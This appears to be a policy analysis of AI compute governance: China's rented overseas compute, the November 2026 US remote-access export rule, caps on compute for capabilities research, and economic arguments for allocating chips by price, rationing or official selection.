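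The estimates come from a model of China's total compute supply. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as frontier compute, because training an advanced model takes many chips working together. Rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up a larger share of frontier compute than of total compute. If nearly all the rented chips are in large clusters, the estimates imply that China has about 6 million H100-equivalents, of which 3.6 million are suitable for frontier training. Only about half of the compute that China doesn't rent would then be suitable for frontier training.

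Epoch AI's data on individual data centres offer a partial check. By ChinaTalk's count, sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The tenants are probably Chinese, but this is an inference. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Inspectors could easily watch three sites, but their true share may be lower, because large data centres are the easiest for outsiders to find.

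There is other evidence that Chinese developers use chips they can't buy. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. They could have got those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

Still, the total is very uncertain. In April ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of all China's compute was rented, then lowered this to a fifth after building a new model. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from earlier in 2026, gave a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower end more likely. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative. They are good enough to show that renting matters a great deal, but a regulator couldn't use them to work out how many chips each developer has.

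### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing sales restrictions.

Under the main test, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any of more than 20 other places, most of them under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips.

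| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 20,000 B200s and rents 300 of them to a Chinese company. Those 300 chips total 10.8 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so the rule does not apply. If it rents out 400, the total is 14.4 million TPP and the rule applies. The rule also applies if two sites rent out 200 each and share work as one system, because it counts linked data centres together.

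As the rule is worded, an exporter then needs a licence to send any advanced chips to that data centre, including chips meant for other customers. One large Chinese tenant could therefore delay an operator's whole supply, which gives operators a reason to turn such tenants away before any official has refused them.

Exporters must also collect evidence of how the data centre they supply screens its tenants, including the tenants' direct and indirect owners. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers intermediaries, such as a company outside China that trains models for a Chinese one.

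The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. The operator then needs permission, even if it had no part in importing them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The oil and rare-earth quotas did not require foreign buyers to get new permission when they changed how they used what they had bought.

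Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case and has not listed the factors it will consider. It expects about 100 more applications a year.

Data centres don't need a licence for compute that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which videos to show a user, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest existing products or content, not generate anything new. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption, because it says that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

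A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Officials think chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, which favours American cloud companies over local ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies. BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

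The rule does not limit the total number of chips. US officials could approve every Chinese tenant in Johor or refuse them all. The rule therefore lets them choose users without a quota, much as export licences let them choose buyers.

The rule also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents a chip installed in Virginia, because the chip has never left the country and so hasn't been exported. ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with this. Until it does, a Chinese developer could lose access to its chips in Malaysia and legally rent the same model in the United States.

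### How much delay, and will officials enforce it?

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays Chinese developers' access to frontier compute. If they have as much in June as they would otherwise have had in March, the delay is three months. In ChinaTalk's model, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops.

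How much the rule stops depends on how much rented compute it covers, how many applications officials approve, and how much of the refused compute still reaches Chinese developers. In ChinaTalk's view, the rule covers nearly all of the visible rented frontier compute. Suppose it covers 95 per cent, officials refuse 70 per cent of that, and a fifth of the refused compute reaches Chinese developers anyway. The rule then stops about 53 per cent (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8), for a delay of five to six months. If officials refuse only 30 per cent and two fifths of the refused compute reaches Chinese developers, the rule stops 17 per cent, and the delay is about two months.

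A cruder calculation gives a delay of similar size. If China's frontier compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as global sales of AI compute recently have, losing a third of it would set developers back about five months. ChinaTalk's model implies more than ten months if the rule stopped all rentals. The model may assume slower growth in China's compute, or that developers would otherwise have rented a larger share by 2028.

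The first reports of delays are consistent with a real effect, but they are weak evidence for it. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source who said the rule could push the Chinese developer Zhipu's next model, due in November, into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. US developers are also trying to stop both companies from training on the outputs of American models, so it will be hard to tell how much of any delay the rule caused.

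BIS may not enforce the rule strictly. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, but BIS has to apply it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen this arrangement before. ChinaTalk notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faces accusations of stalling an earlier crackdown on diverted chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, expects a mixture of strict enforcement and bargaining over the controls in talks with China.

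The recommender exemption could also be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs a lot of compute to recommend videos, but the same chips could train a language model, so someone would have to check how they were being used. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the H200 approvals, has warned that a broad reading of the exemption would make it an enormous loophole.

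The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It then supported a bill that would give it clearer power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now says a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. The law firm WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has all the legal authority it claims. A data centre with a seven-year contract at stake would have good reason to challenge the rule in court.

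US officials can't shut down a data centre in Malaysia, so they rely mainly on a threat to enforce the rule abroad. According to ChinaTalk, operators that don't get a licence face restrictions on future exports. This threat is strongest against operators that need a steady supply of new chips. Informal pressure can also work, at least on American firms. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years, but according to ChinaTalk, Oracle dropped the deal in early November, before the rule came out, because US officials had raised concerns.

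A production quota would make new chips worth more, so an operator would lose more if officials cut off its supply. But excluded developers would also offer higher rents for the chips it already had. An operator with no plans to expand might well accept those offers.

### How much compute does an excluded developer need?

A leak of a few per cent matters little if an excluded developer needs a million chips, but a great deal if it needs ten thousand. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), written by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, suggests that a single training run needs fairly few. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the figure.

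A developer that gets 40 per cent of an H100's peak 8-bit speed needs about 16,000 H100s running for three months to perform 10^26 operations, or about 32,000 with 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast. That is between 1 and 3 per cent of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers rent. Belfield's plan to license the largest models, starting at 10^26 operations, would also have missed most of that year's Claude models.

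The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time as developers find more efficient methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

| Time after the first model | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed for three months |
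| --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 10^26 | 16,000 to 32,000 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,700 to 5,400 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 450 to 900 |

After two years, a cluster of about 750 H100s, small enough to escape the November rule, might be able to train a model that once needed 10^26 operations. This estimate depends on the excluded developer learning of every improvement and on the improvements working equally well on small clusters. Neither is certain, so it would probably take longer than two years, but the compute needed to train such a model is clearly falling.

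Keeping up with the leading developers takes far more compute than a single training run does. If Anthropic had 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is ChinaTalk's estimate, that hardware could have performed 10^26 operations in one to two and a half days. Developers use most of their compute for other work, such as running experiments, producing training data and serving customers. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs have, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

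Moonshot shows how far a developer can get without buying the best chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that the developer relies heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia hardware. McGuire told CFR that a joint US and British government assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

Excluded developers can save compute by training on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation. US developers accuse Moonshot of using this method without permission, though Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement. Excluded developers can also turn to other suppliers. Alibaba says it is training its next models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Triolo doubts that China can yet make enough chips for training, and thinks it will become clear in 2027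 whether Huawei's systems can reliably sustain long training runs.

A government that controls chips can probably keep an excluded developer behind the frontier, perhaps by several months or more. It is much less likely to prevent that developer from ever reaching a particular capability. If officials are worried about a model that can help make a weapon, refusing chips gives them time to prepare, though less if other developers publish their methods.

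### Limiting what companies do with their chips

A government could instead let owners keep their chips but limit what they use them for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this for AI companies. Each company would move most of its compute away from research that makes AI more capable. It would also regularly publish how it uses its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, published the proposal in November 2026.

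In the first of three accounting steps, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as the user, chip type, model and number of hours. For jobs that run a finished model, the company also records whether it will train on the results. The log covers all the compute the company uses, presumably including rented chips.

Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit. An hour on a B200 would count as about 2.3 hours on an H100, based on processing power. AI systems and human staff then decide whether each job counts as capabilities research. The company also estimates how much of its hardware sat idle, for example because new racks were not yet running.

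Finally, it publishes the totals. Larsen and Dean illustrate them with a made-up company before and after it shifts its compute.

| Use | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some of the work for customers also counts towards capabilities, because the company trains on the results. After the shift, this brings the capabilities total to 20 per cent.

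Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that companies would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if they started in January 2027 and limited capabilities research to 15 per cent of their compute. They define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. They don't think a year would be enough to make the explosion safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting, such as Plan A.

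A delay on the order of a year seems plausible. Going from 64 to 15 per cent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, equivalent to about 19 months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. The delay to AI research itself could well be shorter, because the cap doesn't limit the number of researchers or stop them from choosing their experiments more carefully.

Deciding what counts as capabilities research is the hardest part. Larsen and Dean include any job that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that they can't define this crisply and that many cases are borderline. For instance, a program that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning could help safety researchers catch dangerous behaviour and also help the company train a better model. Larsen and Dean think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work labelled as something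 else.

That condition is hard to meet because small errors matter when the cap is low. If capabilities research is capped at 15 per cent of a company's compute, passing off another 5 per cent as safety research gives the company a third more compute for capabilities. The auditor would often have to judge why researchers ran an experiment, which the researchers know far better than the auditor. Similarly, if a customer uses the company's model for the customer's own AI research, the company could record that compute as serving customers.

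One clear advantage of a limit on use over a limit on sales is that it applies no matter who owns the chips. Developer A would have to report any chips it rents from the cloud firm along with its own. But the limit works only for companies that disclose their records. A developer that hides a data centre, or works in a country outside the scheme, escapes the limit, while a ban on selling chips to that developer might still slow it down.

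A uniform cap on use also does not choose among companies. If one company has 2 million H100-equivalents and another has 400,000, a 15 per cent cap leaves them with 300,000 and 60,000 for capabilities research, so the larger company keeps its five-to-one lead. To choose among companies, officials would have to set different percentages for different companies. They could then hold back one developer without taking away any of its chips.

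Because the cap is a percentage, a company can also raise its research compute by getting more chips. The larger company used 1.28 million H100-equivalents for capabilities research before the cap. It could return to that level by expanding to about 8.5 million in total and finding customers for the rest. A quota on chips would make this much harder, so the cap and the quota work better together than alone.

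The cap could change who gets chips under a quota. Suppose developer A wants chips mainly for research and developer B mainly serves customers. With a 15 per cent cap, A might be willing to pay only $45,000 per chip instead of $80,000, while B would still pay $70,000. Under a quota of 800,000 chips, B would then get 300,000, the cloud firm 400,000, and A only 100,000 instead of 500,000. Officials would have moved most of A's chips to other buyers without refusing to let A buy any, but only because A had little use for them beyond research.

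## When is choosing recipients better than letting price decide?

Economists have worked out fairly exactly when some other way of allocating goods works better than price. Most of their reasons concern poor people and essential goods, so they apply to universities better than to AI companies. For AI companies, the main argument for having the government choose who gets chips is safety, and it holds only if officials can tell which developers are dangerous.

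### What price does well and what it leaves out

Developer A knows far better than any official what it could do with another 1,000 chips. Having to pay for them gives it a reason to buy only what it needs, whereas every applicant has a reason to exaggerate if officials give chips away. Auctioning the 800,000 permits in the four-buyer example would also raise between $16 billion and $32 billion, which the government could spend on safety research or on universities. An auction also leaves officials with few decisions to make, so companies gain little by lobbying them.

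The most a buyer would pay for chips is an imperfect guide to how much good they would do. It depends on how much money the buyer has or can raise, and it leaves out harm to others. If someone uses the buyer's model to build a weapon, the buyer's bid won't have reflected the harm to the victims. Harm to others can even raise a bid, as when a company wants to keep chips from a rival. Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, notes that regulators who auction radio spectrum often favour new entrants, because established companies bid extra to keep competitors out.

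### Equal rations

In 1977 Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared a market price with the simplest alternative, giving everyone the same amount. In Weitzman's model, a person facing a price *p* buys

*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*.

*A* and *B* are constants. *ε* is how much more the person needs than the average person does. *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to them. It averages 1 and is higher for the poor. Weitzman's ideal is for each person to get what they would buy if everyone had the same income, which is the average amount plus *ε*. Equal rations miss this ideal by *ε*, and the market misses it by *Bp*(1 − *λ*). If *V* stands for variance, the market has the smaller average squared error when

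*V*(*ε*) > *B*²*p*²*V*(*λ*).

Equal rations work better than price when people differ a lot in what they can afford, but worse when they differ a lot in what they need.

Suppose four university labs share 400 chips. Two need 20 more chips than average and two need 20 fewer. One lab in each pair is rich (*λ* = 0.5) and the other is poor (*λ* = 1.5), and *Bp* is 60.

| Lab | Ideal | Equal rations | Market price |
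| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich, high need | 120 | 100 | 150 |
| Poor, high need | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| Rich, low need | 80 | 100 | 110 |
| Poor, low need | 80 | 100 | 50 |

Equal rations leave every lab 20 chips from its ideal and the market leaves every lab 30 away, so rationing is better. If the labs' needs were 35 chips above or below the average, equal rations would leave each lab 35 away and the market would still leave each 30 away, so price would be better. But a tighter quota could make rationing better again. With only 340 chips to share, the price rises, money matters more, and the market leaves each lab 37.5 chips from its ideal.

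Letting price decide suits AI companies much better than university labs. The companies' needs differ enormously, from a few dozen chips to more than a million. They can also usually raise money for a purchase that will pay off, so an extra dollar is worth roughly the same to most of them. Universities can't raise money as easily, and their budgets may be a poor measure of the quality of their research.

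Weitzman's model leaves out what happens to the money buyers pay, which he warns "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". The model is for goods such as food, medical care and education, where society may want a fair distribution for its own sake. It is hard to see why society would want this for chips going to large companies.

### When a high bid is a bad sign

In Condorelli's model, the government can pursue any goal, such as increasing the public benefit from each chip. Officials can't see this benefit directly, but they know some facts about each buyer and can find out what buyers would pay by charging them.

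If buyers who would pay more also tend to produce more public benefit, the government should sell to the highest bidders, even if it cares nothing about their profits. A critic of auctions therefore has to show more than that the government has goals other than profit.

If the highest bidders tend to produce the least benefit, the government can't fix this by favouring low bidders, because everyone would then bid low. The best it can do is ignore the bids and rank buyers by what it already knows about them, or hold a lottery if it can't tell them apart. It must also ban resale, or the chips will end up with the highest bidders anyway.

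Benefit might also rise with willingness to pay up to a point and then fall, because the buyers willing to pay most are racing to build dangerous models. For buyers who look alike to officials, Condorelli's solution is an auction with a maximum bid and a lottery among those who reach it. Suppose the government sets a quota of 800,000 chips and caps bids at $45,000 per chip, including the permit. A, B and the cloud firm all bid the maximum, and their orders total 1,200,000 chips. If the government draws lots chip by chip, each buyer gets about two thirds of its order. A would get about 333,000 chips instead of 500,000, and officials would not have to judge A.

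Some of Condorelli's assumptions fit companies well, particularly that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, but others don't. The model assumes that each buyer wants only one object and can't resell it, whereas companies want many chips and can rent them out, which makes a resale ban difficult to enforce. The model also treats the benefit from one buyer's chips as independent of who gets the rest, but in a race between two developers, giving one more chips might lead the other to cut its safety testing.

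*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) also takes revenue into account, comparing the social value of giving a buyer one dollar with the value of a dollar that the government can spend on the best available cause. Providing goods free or cheaply can make sense if officials can identify a needy group but can't give it cash, or if the people who would pay least are by far the neediest. When the recipients are corporations, Akbarpour and colleagues expect revenue to matter far more than the buyers' welfare, which favours the market.

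Their results can justify free chips for universities in some cases. Suppose the universities' willingness to pay is spread evenly between $35,000 and $70,000 per chip, and a dollar is equally valuable to each of them. By a formula from one of their examples, the government should give the chips away only if a dollar for universities is worth at least a third more than a dollar of revenue. But if it can give universities grants, it should never give free chips to all of them, because it could sell the chips and spend the revenue on grants. Governments routinely give universities grants, so this is a weak argument for free chips.

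### How much harm would justify refusing A?

None of these three models was written for a good that some buyers might use to hurt outsiders. The four-buyer example gives a rough idea of how much harm would justify overriding price.

In that example, banning the sale of permits moved 450,000 chips from A to the cloud firm and the universities, at a cost of $14.25 billion, or about $31,700 per chip. If only A's use of chips harms other people, the ban is worthwhile when that harm averages more than this amount per chip.

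Officials won't know the exact harm per chip. Suppose they think it is either $40,000 or $10,000. Moving the chips produces a net gain of $3.75 billion at the higher figure and a net loss of $9.75 billion at the lower one, so they would need to be about 72 per cent sure of the higher figure before refusing A made sense.

If they were certain of the higher figure, it would be better to charge A an extra $40,000 per chip and leave the rest to the auction. (Requiring more permits per chip from riskier buyers is a version of this.) A would then get 100,000 chips, because it would outbid the universities even after paying for the harm.

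A charge doesn't make sense when the possible harm is a catastrophe. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and nobody can say how much of a catastrophe to attribute to each chip. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that controls in advance suit harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. This is the best argument for refusing a buyer outright, but it depends on officials correctly identifying which buyer to refuse.

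### Can officials tell which developer is safer?

Sastry and colleagues say compute governance is often a blunt tool that acts long before the risks it targets arise, especially when governments use it to allocate compute or enforce rules. When a developer orders chips, it may not have decided which models to train on them, let alone how to test those models. Officials can review its security, its published policies and the behaviour of its earlier models, but they must guess how the next one will behave. They can also miss simpler facts. For example, the US government licensed H200 sales to New Matrix, whose registered address turned out to be an empty building.

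Ranking developers correctly by how safety-conscious they are may not be enough. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who compete to build a dangerous technology and decide how much to spend on safety. In this model, subsidising compute for one developer usually makes the world safer if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often makes it less safe if the developer is only somewhat more so, plausibly because the competitors cut corners to keep up. Officials would therefore have to know how large the gap is, and misjudging it could make the subsidy harmful.

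Other results from the same model weaken the case for choosing recipients. Subsidising the more productive developer is often better for safety than subsidising the others, and price would tend to favour that developer anyway. Higher compute prices can also make evenly matched developers safer, but only if performance scales faster than safety as they add resources. These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured the quantities they depend on.

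Officials' ranking of developers also has to stay accurate, because a chip works for years after they approve the sale. Managers leave, investors change their demands, and a developer may behave differently once it no longer has to compete for approval. Suppose officials compare two developers and have an 80 per cent chance of picking the safer one. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the two swap places, the chance that the chosen developer is the safer one falls to about 62 per cent after four years, not much better than the 50 per cent from choosing at random.

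The benefit of refusing a developer also depends on its work not simply moving elsewhere. If the cloud firm in the example rents 200,000 of its new chips to A, the net gain falls from $3.75 billion to $1.75 billion. Real developers have other options too, such as getting chips from another country or training on a competitor's outputs. If A's researchers move to B and continue the same work, the public benefits only to the extent that B is safer than A.

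Some dangerous work needs so few chips that the choice of recipient hardly matters. Sastry and colleagues mention AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. They also cite researchers who removed the safety features from one of Meta's language models with a single GPU and $200.

The safety argument therefore works best for buyers who are very different from the rest and likely to stay that way, such as a hostile state's weapons programme. It works badly for ranking the leading AI companies, whose differences are smaller and can change with a new chief executive. Officials might do better to pick projects, which requires judging what the work is for rather than the character of a whole company. Sastry and colleagues, for example, suggest directing compute towards defences, such as those against cyberattacks.

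### Rent-seeking and incumbents

Anne Krueger explained in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) why valuable licences lead to waste even when officials are honest. Companies compete for the licences by lobbying, hiring people with connections, or building whatever qualifies them for more. Where a government gave out import licences in proportion to factory capacity, companies had a reason to build factories they didn't need. Krueger estimated that the rents available from government controls came to 7.3 per cent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were worth about 15 per cent of Turkey's in 1968. The waste could be smaller than these figures, since companies don't always spend as much competing for rents as the rents are worth.

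Free chip permits would be valuable enough to lobby for. In the four-buyer example, 50,000 of them are worth $1 billion to $2 billion. If a company thought lobbying would raise its chance of getting them by 10 percentage points, it could sensibly spend $100 million to $200 million. Nvidia, by comparison, reportedly spent $5 million to defeat the GAIN AI Act. Companies would also put up buildings to qualify for permits if officials allotted them by data-centre capacity.

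Choosing recipients can also protect established companies. If passing a security review costs $20 million, that is $40 per chip for a developer buying 500,000 chips but $20,000 per chip for a start-up buying 1,000. Rules based on past activity, such as the allowance formula that Bornstein and Bedi propose, also tend to protect established companies.

Letting price decide doesn't guarantee newcomers access to chips, since a rich incumbent can outbid a newcomer and may bid extra to shut it out. But a newcomer that finds a backer can win an auction the same day, whereas it needs time to build the track record a government may look for when choosing recipients.

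### Favours and retaliation

Officials who choose which companies get chips can withhold them from a company they dislike. Two 2026 court rulings on Anthropic show how hard it can be to tell a security judgement from a punishment. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

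In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

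A law that let officials refuse chips on broad security grounds would invite the same dispute as the designations, which had nothing to do with chips. The stakes would be higher, because a frontier developer that can't get new chips will fall behind regardless of what its other customers think of it.

Favouritism is harder to prove than retaliation, because the company that benefits has no reason to sue. The US oil programme chose Hess over a competitor in the Virgin Islands without publishing its reasons, so outsiders can't assess the decision. Nor could they assess the H200 licences until a House committee released the records.

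### The dispute over Plan A's rents

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the UK government, raised a broader version of this objection against Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for auctioned permits. Krier wrote that a "cadre of elites" would cap compute and robots and create "state-administered scarcity rents". In Krier's view, the project worries about AI companies gaining too much power but would give control to the state, which has been responsible for more of history's horrors than commerce has.

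The rents would be large. US robot permits in 2032 would be worth $16 trillion at the cap and price that *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, not counting compute permits.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it does not propose a central planner. It expects the plan to put more companies at the frontier and give more countries a say. The plan would also make AI research public so that outsiders could check the regulators' work. The AI Futures Project also argues that the US president can already take over a company's work with the Defense Production Act or cut its revenue with export controls, and that more transparency would make companies harder to bully.

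The reply doesn't directly address the rents. The closest it comes is a comment below it, where one of the plan's authors defends cap-and-trade as the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate. The author concedes that Plan A would involve governments more in AI, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to misuse that power. Another commenter objects that using the president's existing powers uses up political capital and that the government might lose in court. The California ruling supports that objection, though the appeals court's decision supports the AI Futures Project's view that these powers are already considerable.

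An auction is still a fairly good answer to the part of Krier's complaint that concerns companies. If the government sells every permit to the highest bidder and divides the proceeds equally among citizens, no company can get a permit cheaply by lobbying. But someone has to set the cap and decide who may bid, and companies would lobby over those decisions.

The dividend would give voters a reason to prefer whichever cap raised the most money, which might not be the safest one. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. Many people would then depend on permit revenue for their income.

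*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of Plan A, points out that the plan doesn't say how governments would settle disagreements about what to prohibit. Its author sees no guarantee that an international body would have better incentives than the competing companies it is supposed to restrain. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. That may be true of the plan as a whole, but the procedure for deciding who qualifies for permits worth trillions of dollars is too important to leave until later.

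### Which safeguards would help?

Published criteria help companies plan, and help a refused buyer show that officials treated a similar company better. They help less if officials can still refuse a buyer that meets them, as US officials can under the rule on H200 sales. A stricter law would require officials to approve any buyer that met the criteria. It should also require officials to publish each decision, perhaps after a delay to protect business secrets.

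A right of appeal protects against retaliation only if appeals are decided quickly. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon became public in February 2026 and was still before the courts that autumn. The compute in new chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if a developer won its appeal after nine months, its competitors could by then buy roughly twice as much new compute as when it was refused. A deadline would help, but the Drug Enforcement Administration missed its own deadline for medicine quotas every year for more than a decade. The law could treat a missed deadline as approval, at least for orders too small to be dangerous.

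Auctions within a vetted group combine selection with price. Officials decide only who may bid, and the bids determine how many chips each buyer gets. Suppose the quota is 600,000 chips, and chips still cost $30,000 each. With all four buyers in the auction, permits sell for $40,000 each and raise $24 billion. If officials exclude A, the price falls to $20,000 and the auction raises $12 billion. The lost revenue puts pressure on officials to admit a dangerous buyer, but it also makes excluding a company out of spite expensive, and everyone can see the cost.

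For buyers with similar claims and small budgets, such as universities, a lottery among those who pass a basic check would serve much the same purpose as having the government choose recipients. Lobbying couldn't affect the draw, though it could still affect who gets to enter.

Expiry dates let officials revise rankings that have gone out of date. If permission runs out every two years, a mistake does less damage and developers have a continuing reason to behave well. But each renewal also gives officials another chance to punish a company or demand a favour. As a compromise, permission to buy new chips could expire, but owners could keep using the chips they already had unless officials proved a specific breach. Officials would then have less control over a developer that became dangerous later, which is a serious drawback if the danger is catastrophic.

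Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing any compute rules at least once a year, and suggest independent inspectors, court review and protections for whistleblowers. It would also help to split the decisions between agencies. If one agency set the quota and another vetted the buyers, officials could not create extra permits for a company they liked, and a company seeking special treatment would have to persuade both agencies.
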